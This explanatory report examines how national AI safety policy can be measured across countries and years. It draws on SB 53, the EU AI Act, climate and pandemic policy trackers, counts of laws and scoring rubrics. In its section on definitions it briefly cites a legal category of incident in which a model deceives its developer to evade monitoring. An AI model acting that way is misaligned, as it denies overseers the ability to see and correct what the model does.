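# Measuring national government effort and results in AI safety policy over time

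## What counts as a government's effort on AI safety, and what counts as a result?

AI safety policy is government activity that aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, or to limit the harm when they do. It includes laws that require developers to test their systems, public funding for research on risks, and new public bodies with technical staff. Most of it is recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California enacted a law on the most advanced models in September 2025. Measuring this activity means recording what each government has done in a form that can be compared across countries and years. Determining whether it made anyone safer is a separate and much harder task.

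Much of this policy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold often base it on computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

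An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. Under SB 53, for example, theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

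Governments are the most obvious users of such measurements. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urges them to build the capacity to measure AI systems repeatedly over time, so that they can check compliance, compare countries, decide which research to fund and get early warning of new risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) catalogues policies rather than the technology, sorting more than 950 governance documents by the risks, actors and sectors they cover. Such a catalogue can help find gaps. A publication of the same title from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that took part in the project, lists risks from interactions between AI systems among the least covered.

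### Four links

Several steps lie between a government's decision and a reduction in harm, and evidence that one step happened does not show that the next one did. The table defines each step and illustrates it with the first two years of a hypothetical policy, a duty to report AI incidents.

| Link | Definition | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Policy effort | What a government commits: laws and rules adopted, money allocated, institutions created | Parliament obliges developers to report incidents within 15 days and funds a unit of 12 people |
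| Implementation | What public bodies do with those commitments: staffing, guidance, inspections, investigations, penalties | The unit hires staff, opens a portal and investigates 10 of the 40 reports that arrive in the first year |
| Intermediate outcome | A change in how AI developers or users behave | The median time to repair a reported fault drops from 30 days in the first year to 18 in the second |
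| Final outcome | A change in harm suffered or in the probability of future harm | Serious injuries fall from 8 a year to 5, or they stay at 8 |

The idea of such a chain comes from the evaluation of public programmes, where people use the same terms differently. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines inputs as the resources that go into a programme and outputs as the goods and services that come out of it, which the team in charge controls. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the longer-term ones. Political scientists use "output" for the adopted law itself. They also disagree about "outcome". Squatrito and Lundgren, who study international organisations, use it for a change in the behaviour of those a policy targets, while environmental researchers often use it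 for the state of the air or the water. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, guidance for evaluators at development banks, uses the terms "intermediate outcome" and "final outcome", which avoid most of this confusion.

There is good evidence that more government effort does not always bring better results. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2012), in *Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts*, found no unconditional association between changes in clean-air rules and changes in emissions. Steinebach (2022), in *Instrument choice, implementation structures, and the effectiveness of environmental policies*, offers a possible explanation, using data on four air pollutants in 14 OECD countries from 1990 to 2014. Rules that order polluters to cut emissions were associated with lower pollution only where well-equipped and well-designed authorities carried them out. Taxes,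 tradable permits and information schemes showed no significant association with emissions, regardless of how governments ran them. These findings are statistical associations, and air pollution is easier to study than harm from AI because countries have long records of emissions but no comparable records of AI harm.

### One policy, followed down

An observer who has only the invented country's statute and budget can tell whom the duty binds, how fast they must report, what penalty they face and how many posts the treasury will pay for. The observer can then compare the law's stringency, meaning how strongly it requires the conduct it aims at, with that of a neighbour's voluntary guidance, but can't tell whether anyone has filled the posts.

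The unit's annual report settles that. Suppose it shows 9 of the 12 posts filled, 40 reports received and 10 investigated. The investigations are clearly implementation, but the 40 reports are strictly a first, weak intermediate outcome, because developers file them. The staff may have sensibly set aside the other 30 cases as trivial, or they may never have got to them. To tell which, an observer would need the unit's criteria for opening an investigation and the age of the cases still waiting. If 60 reports arrive the next year, the danger has not necessarily grown, because the count also rises when developers become more willing to report.

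Faster repairs are the first sign that the policy may have changed how companies work. But the unit has no figure for the year before the law, when nobody had to report anything, so it can compare only the first year with the second. Developers may also have acquired better repair tools in the meantime, or a large customer may have demanded quicker fixes. The relevant comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had parliament not passed the law. According to ECG, the situation before a programme began is an acceptable substitute for the counterfactual near the top of the chain. For example, the unit's 10 investigations would not have taken place without it. The substitute becomes less reliable further down the chain, as outside influences grow.

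At the bottom, the numbers are small and the outside influences are large. If the true rate of serious injury stayed at 8 a year and injuries occurred independently, chance alone would produce 5 or fewer in about one year in five (from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events). So the fall from 8 to 5 is weak evidence that the danger declined, and even weaker evidence that the policy caused a decline. Conversely, if injuries stay at 8 while use of AI doubles, harm per use has halved, and the policy may have worked well. The count is close to useless for catastrophes, since a country that had none before the law and none after it has learned very little about their probability.

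A national total can also leave out harm that has moved to another country. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that evaluation should go beyond compliance to effects on the whole system, including redistributed risk and new kinds of failure. If developers in the invented country respond to the law by moving their riskiest trials abroad, that country's figures improve while those of the country hosting the trials get worse.

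People record effort partly because there is often nothing else to record yet. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that officials write AI rules before anyone can observe the results, and proposes judging the preconditions of protection in the meantime. It separates three of these preconditions, which are whether a policy recognises particular harms and groups, whether anyone tracks outcomes, and whether people who suffer harm can complain and have the problem corrected. There is also a less flattering reason. *Shifting from Output to Outcome* (Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri, 2017) reviews the arguments in public management and finds several that encourage politicians and managers to stay with outputs and ignore outcomes. The same temptation exists in this field, where some country indices blend several links into one score.

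California comes fairly close to the invented country. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures.

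By May 2026 the office had a working portal, open to developers and the public through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and the office will start producing its own report on incidents in 2027. Until then, outside observers can confirm that the duty and the portal exist but can say almost nothing about the rest of the chain.

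### Where AI safety policy ends

Much of what governments do about AI, such as subsidising industry, promoting the use of AI and running training schemes, is general AI policy and has little to do with safety. Singapore, for example, has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Counting such measures as safety effort would make the countries that spend the most on AI look the safest.

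Prabhakar and colleagues, whose framework covers seven countries and the European Union, score innovation and economic benefit in a separate category. They exclude a country's computing capacity, wealth and workforce from the score. By default, innovation makes up 20% of the total, as does each of the other four categories, so readers interested in safety should use the safety category's score instead of the total.

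A workable test is whether a provision requires, funds or rewards conduct meant to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. The test applies to each provision separately because laws often combine safety measures with other policies. SB 53, for example, contains the reporting duty but also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and innovation, if the state provides the money. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, puts both parts in a single record, which suits a catalogue but makes safety effort harder to measure. Public compute passes the test only to the extent that a government reserves it for safety research or for testing by independent experts, rather than for general use.

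Chip export controls are harder to classify. They stop foreign companies from buying advanced processors, and supporters can argue that this keeps dangerous capabilities from hostile users. But the controls do not require anyone to make a system safer, and governments also use them for military and commercial advantage. Prabhakar and colleagues treat them as context, which seems the better default. An observer who considers export controls the most important safety policy can still count them, provided they announce that choice before they start counting and also report a total without them.

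Whether deepfake bans, which prohibit certain fabricated images or recordings of real people, count as AI safety policy depends on which harms are included. The person in a fake sexual image has been harmed through the use of an AI system, so the ban is safety policy on a broad reading. That harm falls well outside the California Legislature's definition of "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It is practical to include such bans and label them by type of harm. Otherwise, a count of laws will rank a country with five deepfake statutes and no rule for frontier developers above a country with one such rule and no deepfake statutes.

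In military AI, a rule that a human must approve each strike counts as safety policy, but a programme to build autonomous weapons does not. Evidence is hard to get because armed forces keep much of this work secret and civilian laws tend not to cover it. SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Prabhakar and colleagues use a distinction that helps here. They mark a provision "absent" only when a proper search supports that finding, and "not scorable" when the search cannot settle the matter.

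General product-liability law makes companies pay for injuries their products cause, which gives them a reason to prevent those injuries. A keyword search for AI laws misses such a law if it never mentions AI. For example, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes that the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. A tracker of AI-specific instruments would record this as a retreat, even though the Union had revised its general product-liability directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI. It is sensible to count general law where its text or a court ruling clearly extends it to AI systems, and to label it as general.

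### The country as the unit

National governments are a natural unit of comparison because they can pass binding laws, raise money and impose penalties, and because they usually publish what they decide. The comparison should cover each government's whole policy portfolio, meaning all the official instruments in force or adopted on a stated date. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that if the unit were a single famous law, an evaluator could pick the most favourable document.

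This arrangement is harder to apply to federal states. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted only until January 2025, and state law supplies many of the binding rules. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude subnational law unless an assessment declares otherwise, so by default the American record would omit SB 53, although it binds some of the world's most important AI developers. An observer who includes state law has no obvious way to decide how much one state's rule should count towards a national score.

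The European Union raises the opposite difficulty because it is not a country but legislates for 27 of them. Crediting every member state with the AI Act would count one decision 27 times, while leaving the Act out would make France or Germany look almost unregulated. The European Commission, including its AI Office, shares enforcement with authorities in the member states. It seems fairest to credit the Union with adopting the Act and to credit implementation to whichever body carries it out.

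Many countries host no frontier developer. One of them could copy SB 53 word for word, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and receive no reports because the law covers no domestic company. The law would count as policy effort on paper, but the lack of reports would not be evidence of either safety or neglect. Such a government can still set conditions for the sale or public purchase of foreign systems, or pay for its own testing. But its residents use models that companies build and correct elsewhere, so a fall in harm there may be due more to lawmakers in California or the European Union than to its own.

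## How do climate and pandemic trackers measure what governments do?

Climate researchers have been recording government effort for much longer than anyone has in AI, and the COVID-19 pandemic prompted a second large but hurried attempt. Together, three projects show most of what an observer of AI safety policy could borrow. The OECD scores climate policies from 0 to 10. A team at Oxford University scored pandemic restrictions for each day from 1 January 2020. Climate Action Tracker, run by the research organisations Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, compares national targets and policies with modelled emissions.

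### The OECD's climate framework

The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework is a database of policies that reduce greenhouse gas emissions. According to the OECD's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, it has 130 variables, grouped into 56 policies, for 50 countries from 1990 onwards. For example, feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price to producers of renewable electricity, have four variables: the price and the contract length, each for solar and for wind. The edition used in the OECD's *Climate Action Monitor 2025* has 272 variables and 87 policies for 97 jurisdictions.

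The framework records both whether a country has adopted a policy and how stringent the policy is. The OECD illustrates the difference using the European Union's emissions trading system, under which companies need permits to emit greenhouse gases. A record of adoption would show only that the system started in 2005. But the price of a permit rose from under €5 to €80 between 2005 and 2022, which the OECD credits to government intervention, and the stringency score can reflect that increase. The score can also reflect price changes that no legislator voted for. The OECD reports that the price fell from €83 to €65 in 2023–24, even though the system was expanding to cover shipping.

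The OECD converts policies as different as a carbon price and a building standard to scores on one scale. For a carbon tax, it ranks every nonzero rate that any country in the sample has charged in any year and divides the list into ten equal groups. Rates in the highest group score 10, those in the next group score 9, and so on down to 1. A country without the tax scores 0. For example, a rate higher than 73% of the others would score 8.

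Many building standards don't come as a single number, so they need another rule. If the database sorts energy codes for new buildings into five grades, for example, the grades score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If a variable records only whether a measure exists, a country that has the measure scores 10. This last rule is the crudest part of the method, because a weak measure recorded this way outscores a carbon tax that is higher than most.

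The scores are relative to what countries have done. A 10 for a carbon tax means that the rate is in the highest tenth on record, which may still be far too low to meet the country's target. The OECD has fixed the cutoffs between scores using data up to 2022, so a country's score doesn't fall when other countries do more. When it updates the cutoffs, perhaps every five years, it will recalculate the whole series.

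Finally, the OECD takes the unweighted mean of the variables in each policy, then of the policies in each of 15 modules (such as market-based measures for electricity), then of the modules in each of three blocks (sectoral, cross-sectoral and international). Anyone who wants one figure per country can average either the three blocks or the 56 policies. The choice matters because 36 of the 56 policies are sectoral. A country that scored 8 on every sectoral policy and 2 on all the others would get 5.9 by averaging the policies and 4.0 by averaging the blocks.

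A missing value means that the OECD doesn't know whether the policy exists, but it generally counts the value as 0 in its averages. For the last five years, it instead reuses the most recent known value. In the 2025 edition, it did this for 16 of the 87 policies for 2024. The OECD reports that climate action grew by only 1% that year, after averaging 10% a year from 2010 to 2021. Reused values show no change, so they could hide some growth, although the OECD thinks the real figures are unlikely to alter its main results.

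### Does a higher score go with lower emissions?

*The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (Nachtigall, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) averages all 56 policies into one index and compares it with emissions in 48 countries from 2000 to 2021. The regression controls for economic output, population, the rule of law and several other influences, as well as permanent differences between countries and shocks that hit all countries in the same year.

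An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the average country's increase between 2015 and 2020, was associated with about 12% lower emissions. Most of the association came from economies using less energy per unit of output. The index had no significant association with the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy.

Stringency also did better than a simple count of policies. In a regression that included both, the index was still associated with carbon dioxide emissions, but the count no longer was. For the count alone, the paper reports a reduction of about 7% for each added policy in its text, but the coefficient in its table, −0.007 on the logarithm of emissions, corresponds to about 0.7%. The smaller figure must be right, because at 7% each, thirty extra policies would have cut a country's emissions by almost 90%.

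Nachtigall and colleagues caution against interpreting these effects causally. They use the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that emissions are driving policy, but their regression can't rule out the effects of other changes within a country, such as a steelworks closing in the years when the government tightens its rules. Isolating the effect of a single policy requires much more than an index. They also extrapolate to a 28% reduction over the whole period, but advise care with that figure, partly because it ignores how economies adjust over two decades.

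### Objections to the OECD's scores

The framework records laws as written and has no data on enforcement. Nachtigall and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could add it. They also argue that countries with more and stricter policies presumably carried them out, since those countries cut emissions further. This is reasonable, but it infers enforcement from the final outcome, so it works only where someone has measured that outcome.

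Steinebach, Hinterleitner and colleagues (2024), in *A review of national climate policies via existing databases*, compared six such databases and found that the OECD's scores are difficult to compare across instruments. Each instrument has its own scoring method, so comparing the stringency of a tax with that of a ban may mislead. Scores also cluster at 5 and 10, because most variables are scored either 0 or 10 and a policy with one of each averages 5. The scale looks fine-grained but often records only yes or no. The reviewers attribute this to the variety of climate policies. They don't call it a defect of the dataset, which they recommend for studying the effects of policies.

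They also criticized all six databases for containing little information on whether the administration has the people and powers to carry out a policy. The OECD's closest variable records whether a country has a climate advisory body.

The OECD tells critics not to read the scores as marks for performance. A high carbon tax in a rich country may achieve less than a low one in a country with many cheap ways to cut emissions. It says equal weights avoid a judgement about which policies matter most, and users can download the components and apply their own weights. This is fair, but equal weighting is still a judgement, and people will use a published score between 0 and 10 to rank countries, whatever the OECD advises.

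The first edition of the OECD's framework, which Nachtigall, Lutz and colleagues (2022) described in a working paper, covered the United States. By 2025 the country had withheld its data because, in the OECD's account, it was concerned that the framework didn't fully or accurately capture American climate action. The 2025 edition added tax credits for renewable energy and already included some state-level schemes, but the United States remained the only OECD member outside it. Countries validate their own entries, which improves accuracy, but relying on their cooperation means the database can lose an important country.

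### The Oxford COVID-19 tracker

Pandemic policy changed too fast for annual data. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracker that covers more than 180 countries and 19 policy areas. Hundreds of volunteers collected the data, according to the project's entry on citizenscience.eu.

For most areas, the coders used an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. School closure, for example, was coded 0 for no measure, 1 for a recommendation, 2 for compulsory closure of some levels of schooling, and 3 for compulsory closure of all levels. A separate flag showed whether the measure applied to the whole country or only part of it. Where regions differed, the coders recorded the strictest rule and flagged it as partial.

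The team's stringency index combines nine of these indicators, eight on restrictions and one on public information. Each gets a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the recorded level and N is the highest level on that scale. F is 1 if the indicator has a geographical flag and 0 if it doesn't. f is 1 for a measure covering the whole country and 0 for a partial one. A partial measure therefore loses half a level. If there is no measure, the score is 0. The index for the day is the simple average of the nine scores, as in this invented example.

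| Indicator | Policy on the day | Level / maximum | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | All closed | 3 / 3 | Whole country | 100.0 |
| Workplaces | Some sectors closed | 2 / 3 | Whole country | 66.7 |
| Public events | Cancelled | 2 / 2 | Whole country | 100.0 |
| Gatherings | Limit set between 11 and 100 people | 3 / 4 | Whole country | 75.0 |
| Public transport | No measure | 0 / 2 | None | 0.0 |
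| Staying at home | Recommended | 1 / 3 | One region | 16.7 |
| Travel within the country | Advice against it | 1 / 2 | One region | 25.0 |
| International travel | Arrivals from some places banned | 3 / 4 | No flag | 75.0 |
| Public information | Coordinated campaign | 2 / 2 | Whole country | 100.0 |
| **Index** | | | | **62.0** |

Because the data have a value for every day, an analyst can follow each tightening and loosening of the rules. Suppose that the next day the government reopens schools everywhere except in one region. The strictest rule still applies in that region, so the level stays at 3 and only the flag changes. The school score falls from 100 to 83.3 and the index from 62.0 to 60.2, even though most children are back in class.

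The project warned users that the index records the number and strictness of policies, not how appropriate or effective a country's response was. According to the entry on citizenscience.eu, the tracker collects data on which measures "are working", but the index cannot show this. The Blavatnik School of Government, the Oxford department that ran the tracker, wrote that there was "still much to learn about what works best" and left the causal links to further analysis. A University of Oxford feature also presents the most effective approach as an open question that nobody could answer without an accurate record of what happened and when.

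One criticism of the index is that its nine indicators count equally, so an information campaign adds as much as closing every school. The team chose a simple average because it is transparent and easy to interpret, and published the components so that others could apply their own weights. Another criticism is that a national figure hides regional differences, as the school example shows. Hale and colleagues' dataset partly addresses this by including subnational data for several countries.

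Official rules can also differ a good deal from what people do. The team therefore used the index alongside other evidence, and the Blavatnik School of Government says the paper shows how to combine it with behavioural and epidemiological data. For example, data on people's movements can show whether they stayed at home when told to, which is an intermediate outcome.

The scales became outdated within about two years, once governments exempted vaccinated people from some restrictions. A single level no longer described the rules that everyone faced, so the team had to record separate values for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Any scale designed early in a policy field's development is likely to have the same problem.

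### Climate Action Tracker: comparing effort with a goal

A country could score well on both of these indices and still be doing far too little. Climate Action Tracker addresses this by rating a government's targets and policies separately. Its analysts estimate what a country's emissions will be, usually in 2030, if the government meets its target and if it only continues its current policies. They compare both estimates with modelled emissions paths and assign ratings that range from "critically insufficient" to compatible with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C warming limit. When a target rates better than the policies, the government has promised larger emissions cuts than its current policies are expected to achieve.

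The OECD makes a similar but simpler calculation, using straight lines where Climate Action Tracker uses models. Suppose, for example, that a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and has promised to reach 78 million by 2030 and zero by 2050. A straight line from 2019 to the 2030 target passes through 92 million in 2023. If the country actually emitted 96.6 million that year, it was 5% above the line, and the OECD calls this excess the delivery gap. But a straight line from 2019 to zero in 2050 passes through about 64.5 million in 2030, and the promised 78 million is 21% above that. The country is therefore slightly behind on a target that is much too weak for its long-term promise, and a single combined score would not show the two failures separately.

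These numbers are meaningful because they can be compared with a global goal. The OECD estimates that if every country met its 2030 target, the world would emit about 52.5 billion tonnes that year, compared with 33 billion on a path consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Critics can reasonably object that dividing a global path among countries involves moral choices. A model that minimizes the worldwide cost of reducing emissions may assign large cuts to a poor country because cuts are cheap there. A division based on wealth and past emissions requires far more of rich countries. Climate Action Tracker has responded by measuring countries against both what would be cost-effective within their borders and what would be their fair share of the effort. This makes the disagreement visible but can't settle it, and the ratings still depend on assumptions about technology and growth that may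 prove wrong.

### What transfers to AI safety

Recording which policies governments adopt takes the least information, and that information is available for AI safety because governments publish most of their laws, budgets and institutional decisions, with dates. Judging by the climate databases, adoption also appears to be the most reliable thing to measure. Steinebach and colleagues compared five of the six databases they studied and found an average correlation of 0.54 in how much new policy the databases recorded for each country and year, but only 0.35 for the mix of instruments. Only two of the six measured stringency, one as a level and the other only as a direction of change.

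Stringency scores also require a list of policy measures and some grounds for thinking that each one helps. For climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplies a list, and the OECD's framework covered 75% of the instrument types on it in 2022 and around 90% in 2025. Nachtigall and colleagues say that every policy they included has been shown to help reduce emissions. They left out requirements to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel because growing the crops can change land use and increase emissions.

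AI safety has the beginnings of such a list, including incident reporting, testing before release and published safety plans. But it lacks comparable evidence about which of these measures work, so an index could unknowingly give full marks for an ineffective one, as a climate index might for a biofuel mandate.

The OECD's decile method would be hard to apply to AI policy even with a good list. Fifty countries over 33 years give up to 1,650 observations for each variable. Five jurisdictions from 2023 to 2026 would give only 20, or two per decile, and most of the other countries that could be added would score zero. Some of the few numbers in AI laws are also hard to rank. A 24-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but a threshold of 10^26 operations covers more models each year as developers use more computing power, even if the law stays the same.

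Oxford's ordinal levels seem a better fit. A coder could record incident reporting as absent, voluntary, mandatory for some developers or mandatory for all, and update the entry on the day a rule changes. The geographical flag would also let the American record include California's law, but the adjustment would be arbitrary, since it deducts half a level whether a state hosts one minor developer or most of the leading ones.

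Researchers can calculate the OECD and Oxford scores without data on final outcomes, but they need those data to check whether a higher score corresponds to better results. They can compare the climate index with tonnes of emissions and the pandemic index with deaths. Countries count both imperfectly, but the units are clear. AI safety has no such unit and no comparable record of harm, so there is not yet an outcome variable for a regression like Nachtigall and colleagues'. An AI stringency index could therefore describe effort accurately without providing a way to check whether that effort reduces harm.

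Climate Action Tracker's method is the hardest to apply to AI safety. It needs a measurable outcome, a model that links policies to that outcome, and a goal that governments have agreed on. AI safety has no agreed goal, and no model can estimate how much a testing requirement changes the probability of disaster with anything like the confidence of an emissions forecast. The tracker's separation of promises from policies is still worth copying, because an observer can check whether a government that promised a safety institute has funded one without knowing how much safety the world needs.

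## How are laws, money and institutions recorded so that countries and years can be compared?

The simplest record of effort is a count of laws. The best-known count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics. Its national figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, and include only laws enacted in G20 countries. By this count, the G20 countries had no AI-related laws in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. Over the decade, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy 9, the United Kingdom 6 and China 1.

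China's low total probably reflects how a law is defined more than a lack of rules. Prabhakar and colleagues describe binding rules that Chinese agencies have issued on synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. A count of legislation would miss these because regulators wrote them. The European Union belongs to the G20 but is missing because Stanford HAI's totals are for individual countries, so the AI Act appears to add nothing to any country's total.

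For the American states, Stanford HAI does its own search of all 50 legislatures' websites and includes a bill if its final enacted text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". It found 150 such laws for 2025, compared with fewer than 10 for 2020. California has passed 62 since 2016, more than twice as many as any other state, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none. California's 62 shouldn't be compared with the 25 for Congress, because the phrase rule doesn't apply to the national figures, for which the policy chapter gives no search terms.

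The phrase rule is useful mainly because other people can repeat the search. But it counts a school-funding law that mentions artificial intelligence once and misses a strict law on "automated decision systems" that never uses the phrase. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the rule probably captures only part of state policy.

Every law that qualifies then counts as one. The American Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, is on Stanford HAI's list because it covers deepfakes. It adds as much to its country's total as South Korea's AI Basic Act, which regulates AI in consequential fields such as healthcare, has separate provisions for models above a computing threshold, and requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. Stanford HAI warns that its count treats such different laws equally, and notes that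 a large statute with many AI provisions still counts only once.

The total can even rise when a legislature limits regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act restricts the government's power to regulate how people use computing resources. It also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, so the same act contains safety policy and something close to its opposite. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a similar complaint in *Mapping AI Policy* about the more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025. The bills deal with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, but the media call all of them "AI legislation".

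### Catalogues of policies

The OECD.AI Policy Navigator is an online repository of laws and other policy records covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. One entry, OECD's *AI Barometer* (2025), describes a British analysis of AI's opportunities and risks in five sectors, which drew on more than 120 experts. A national contact point added the entry in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December.

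Officials know their own programmes and can read the documents in the original language, so it makes sense to let them fill in the database. But they have more reason to add a new initiative than to update the entry for one that has ended, and a country with a diligent contact person will seem more active than one without. The date someone added an entry is also a poor guide to when the policy began, so anyone building a time series has to look up the policy's own dates.

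The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies about 1,000 documents from AGORA, the CSET collection mentioned earlier. According to the map, most are English-language documents from the United States, and the majority are federal. This is fine for studying American policy, but in a comparison of countries the totals would mostly reflect where AGORA's staff had looked. CSET and its partners describe the patterns they find as indicative and plan to add more jurisdictions.

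The MIT AI Risk Initiative also sorts the documents by legal type. Hard law creates obligations that a court or agency can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, declarations and other texts that rely on voluntary compliance. A third category, for everything else, includes company policies and experiments such as regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. Most of the documents are hard law. A record of effort also needs to label the stage each document has reached, because a bill creates no binding obligations until it passes.

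The website *AI Policy Tracker Tracker* compares AI policy databases and lists what they tend to omit, including procurement rules, voluntary commitments, court cases and penalties. Most also cover nothing below state level, which leaves out the AI rules of cities such as New York, San Jose and Baltimore. Databases can also close. The research group AlgorithmWatch catalogued more than 160 ethical guidelines for AI, but the catalogue went dormant in 2024, and anyone using it for a time series would have had to continue the work themselves.

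### Recording how strong a policy is

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework, which appeared in August 2026, gives a procedure for recording what a policy requires. Before scoring, the evaluator lists the official instruments, with the title, date and legal status of each, and fixes a cutoff date. This order stops an evaluator from adding a favourable document after seeing a weak result. The paper's own descriptions of national policy run to 15 August 2026.

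The framework divides its 25 criteria into narrower sub-criteria. The evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 and must cite the provision that supports the score. Each score has a written description, called an anchor. The examples in this table are invented.

| Score | Anchor | Example: a duty to report AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent: a defined search finds no relevant provision | No official document mentions reporting |
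| 2 | Vague: the policy acknowledges the issue but commits nobody to anything | A strategy encourages the sharing of incident data |
| 3 | Partial: there is a concrete provision, but important details are missing | A law requires reports but sets no deadline |
| 4 | Clear: the provisions cover the main points and explain how they operate | The law names the developers, the deadline and the agency |
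| 5 | Fully specified: the provisions also cover procedure, review and enforcement where these are relevant | The law adds penalties and rules for investigations |

The evaluator chooses the highest anchor whose whole description fits. The scale is ordinal, like those of the Oxford pandemic tracker.

Legal force has its own sub-criterion. If an evaluator considers only the named AI instruments, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each get a 5 for legal force, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gets a 2 because it is voluntary official guidance. Singapore can still score well for how clearly the guidance describes a practice. Penalties are also worth recording separately, because a law may not include them. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute but contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies, although the government can request information, issue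 guidance and disclose noncompliance.

The framework's distinction between "absent" and "not scorable", described earlier, can change a result considerably. Suppose three of a criterion's four sub-criteria score 4, 4 and 3, and the evaluator can't find the regulation needed to judge the fourth. Scoring the fourth as absent gives an average of 3.0. Leaving it out, as Prabhakar and colleagues require, gives 3.7, with a note that the score covers 75% of the sub-criteria. Leaving it out is fairer to countries whose documents are hard to obtain or translate. It could also favour a government that publishes only its best policies, so the coverage figure should always appear next to the score.

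Prabhakar and colleagues don't publish scores for any country's full portfolio. Their marks for legal force are an illustration, and the researchers describe the scoring of complete portfolios by several independent evaluators as the next task. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that two evaluators would reach similar scores. Prabhakar and colleagues also concede that the method favours what governments write down. A well-drafted law with weak enforcement can score higher than an institution that works well but has no detailed published rules.

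*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) publishes scores for 21 individual documents, including the AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement from the 2023 summit on AI safety) and the safety policies of several AI companies. Each document is scored from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. A 0 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and a 1 means it mentions the risk without any operative provision. A document with specific requirements or recommendations scores 2, and one that backs them with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body scores 3.

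The average of the 609 scores is 0.64. Franklin also groups the risks into eight domains and reports that 58% of the resulting scores are 0, 30% are 1, 10% are 2 and 2% are 3, which implies an average of about 0.56. The grouping presumably explains the difference, but Franklin gives no rule for converting a domain's average into a whole number.

More seriously, Franklin writes that no company's policy scores 3 on any risk, yet gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 in two domains. An average above 2 is impossible unless at least one score is 3. Franklin appears to have done the coding alone, and the post reports no second coder and no measure of agreement. Franklin gives excerpts and reasons for the scores and invites readers to dispute them, but a second coder would probably have noticed the problem before publication.

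The low average is also weaker evidence of poor coverage than it seems. If a country had 29 laws, each of which fully regulated one of the 29 risks (a score of 3) and ignored the rest, every risk would have an enforceable law, but the average score would be 3 divided by 29, or about 0.1. An observer who wants to know how well a government covers the risks should take the best score for each risk across all its documents. Franklin's finding that enforcement is rare is better supported, at least for these documents, although they include declarations and company policies, which could hardly have included legal penalties.

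### Money

Public spending goes through several stages. A minister announces a sum, the legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it), an agency obligates it by signing a contract or awarding a grant, and the treasury pays. The amount can shrink at any stage. For example, a minister may announce money that was already promised, or an agency may cancel a contract. Each stage therefore needs its own column, so that nobody compares the amount announced in one country with the amount paid in another.

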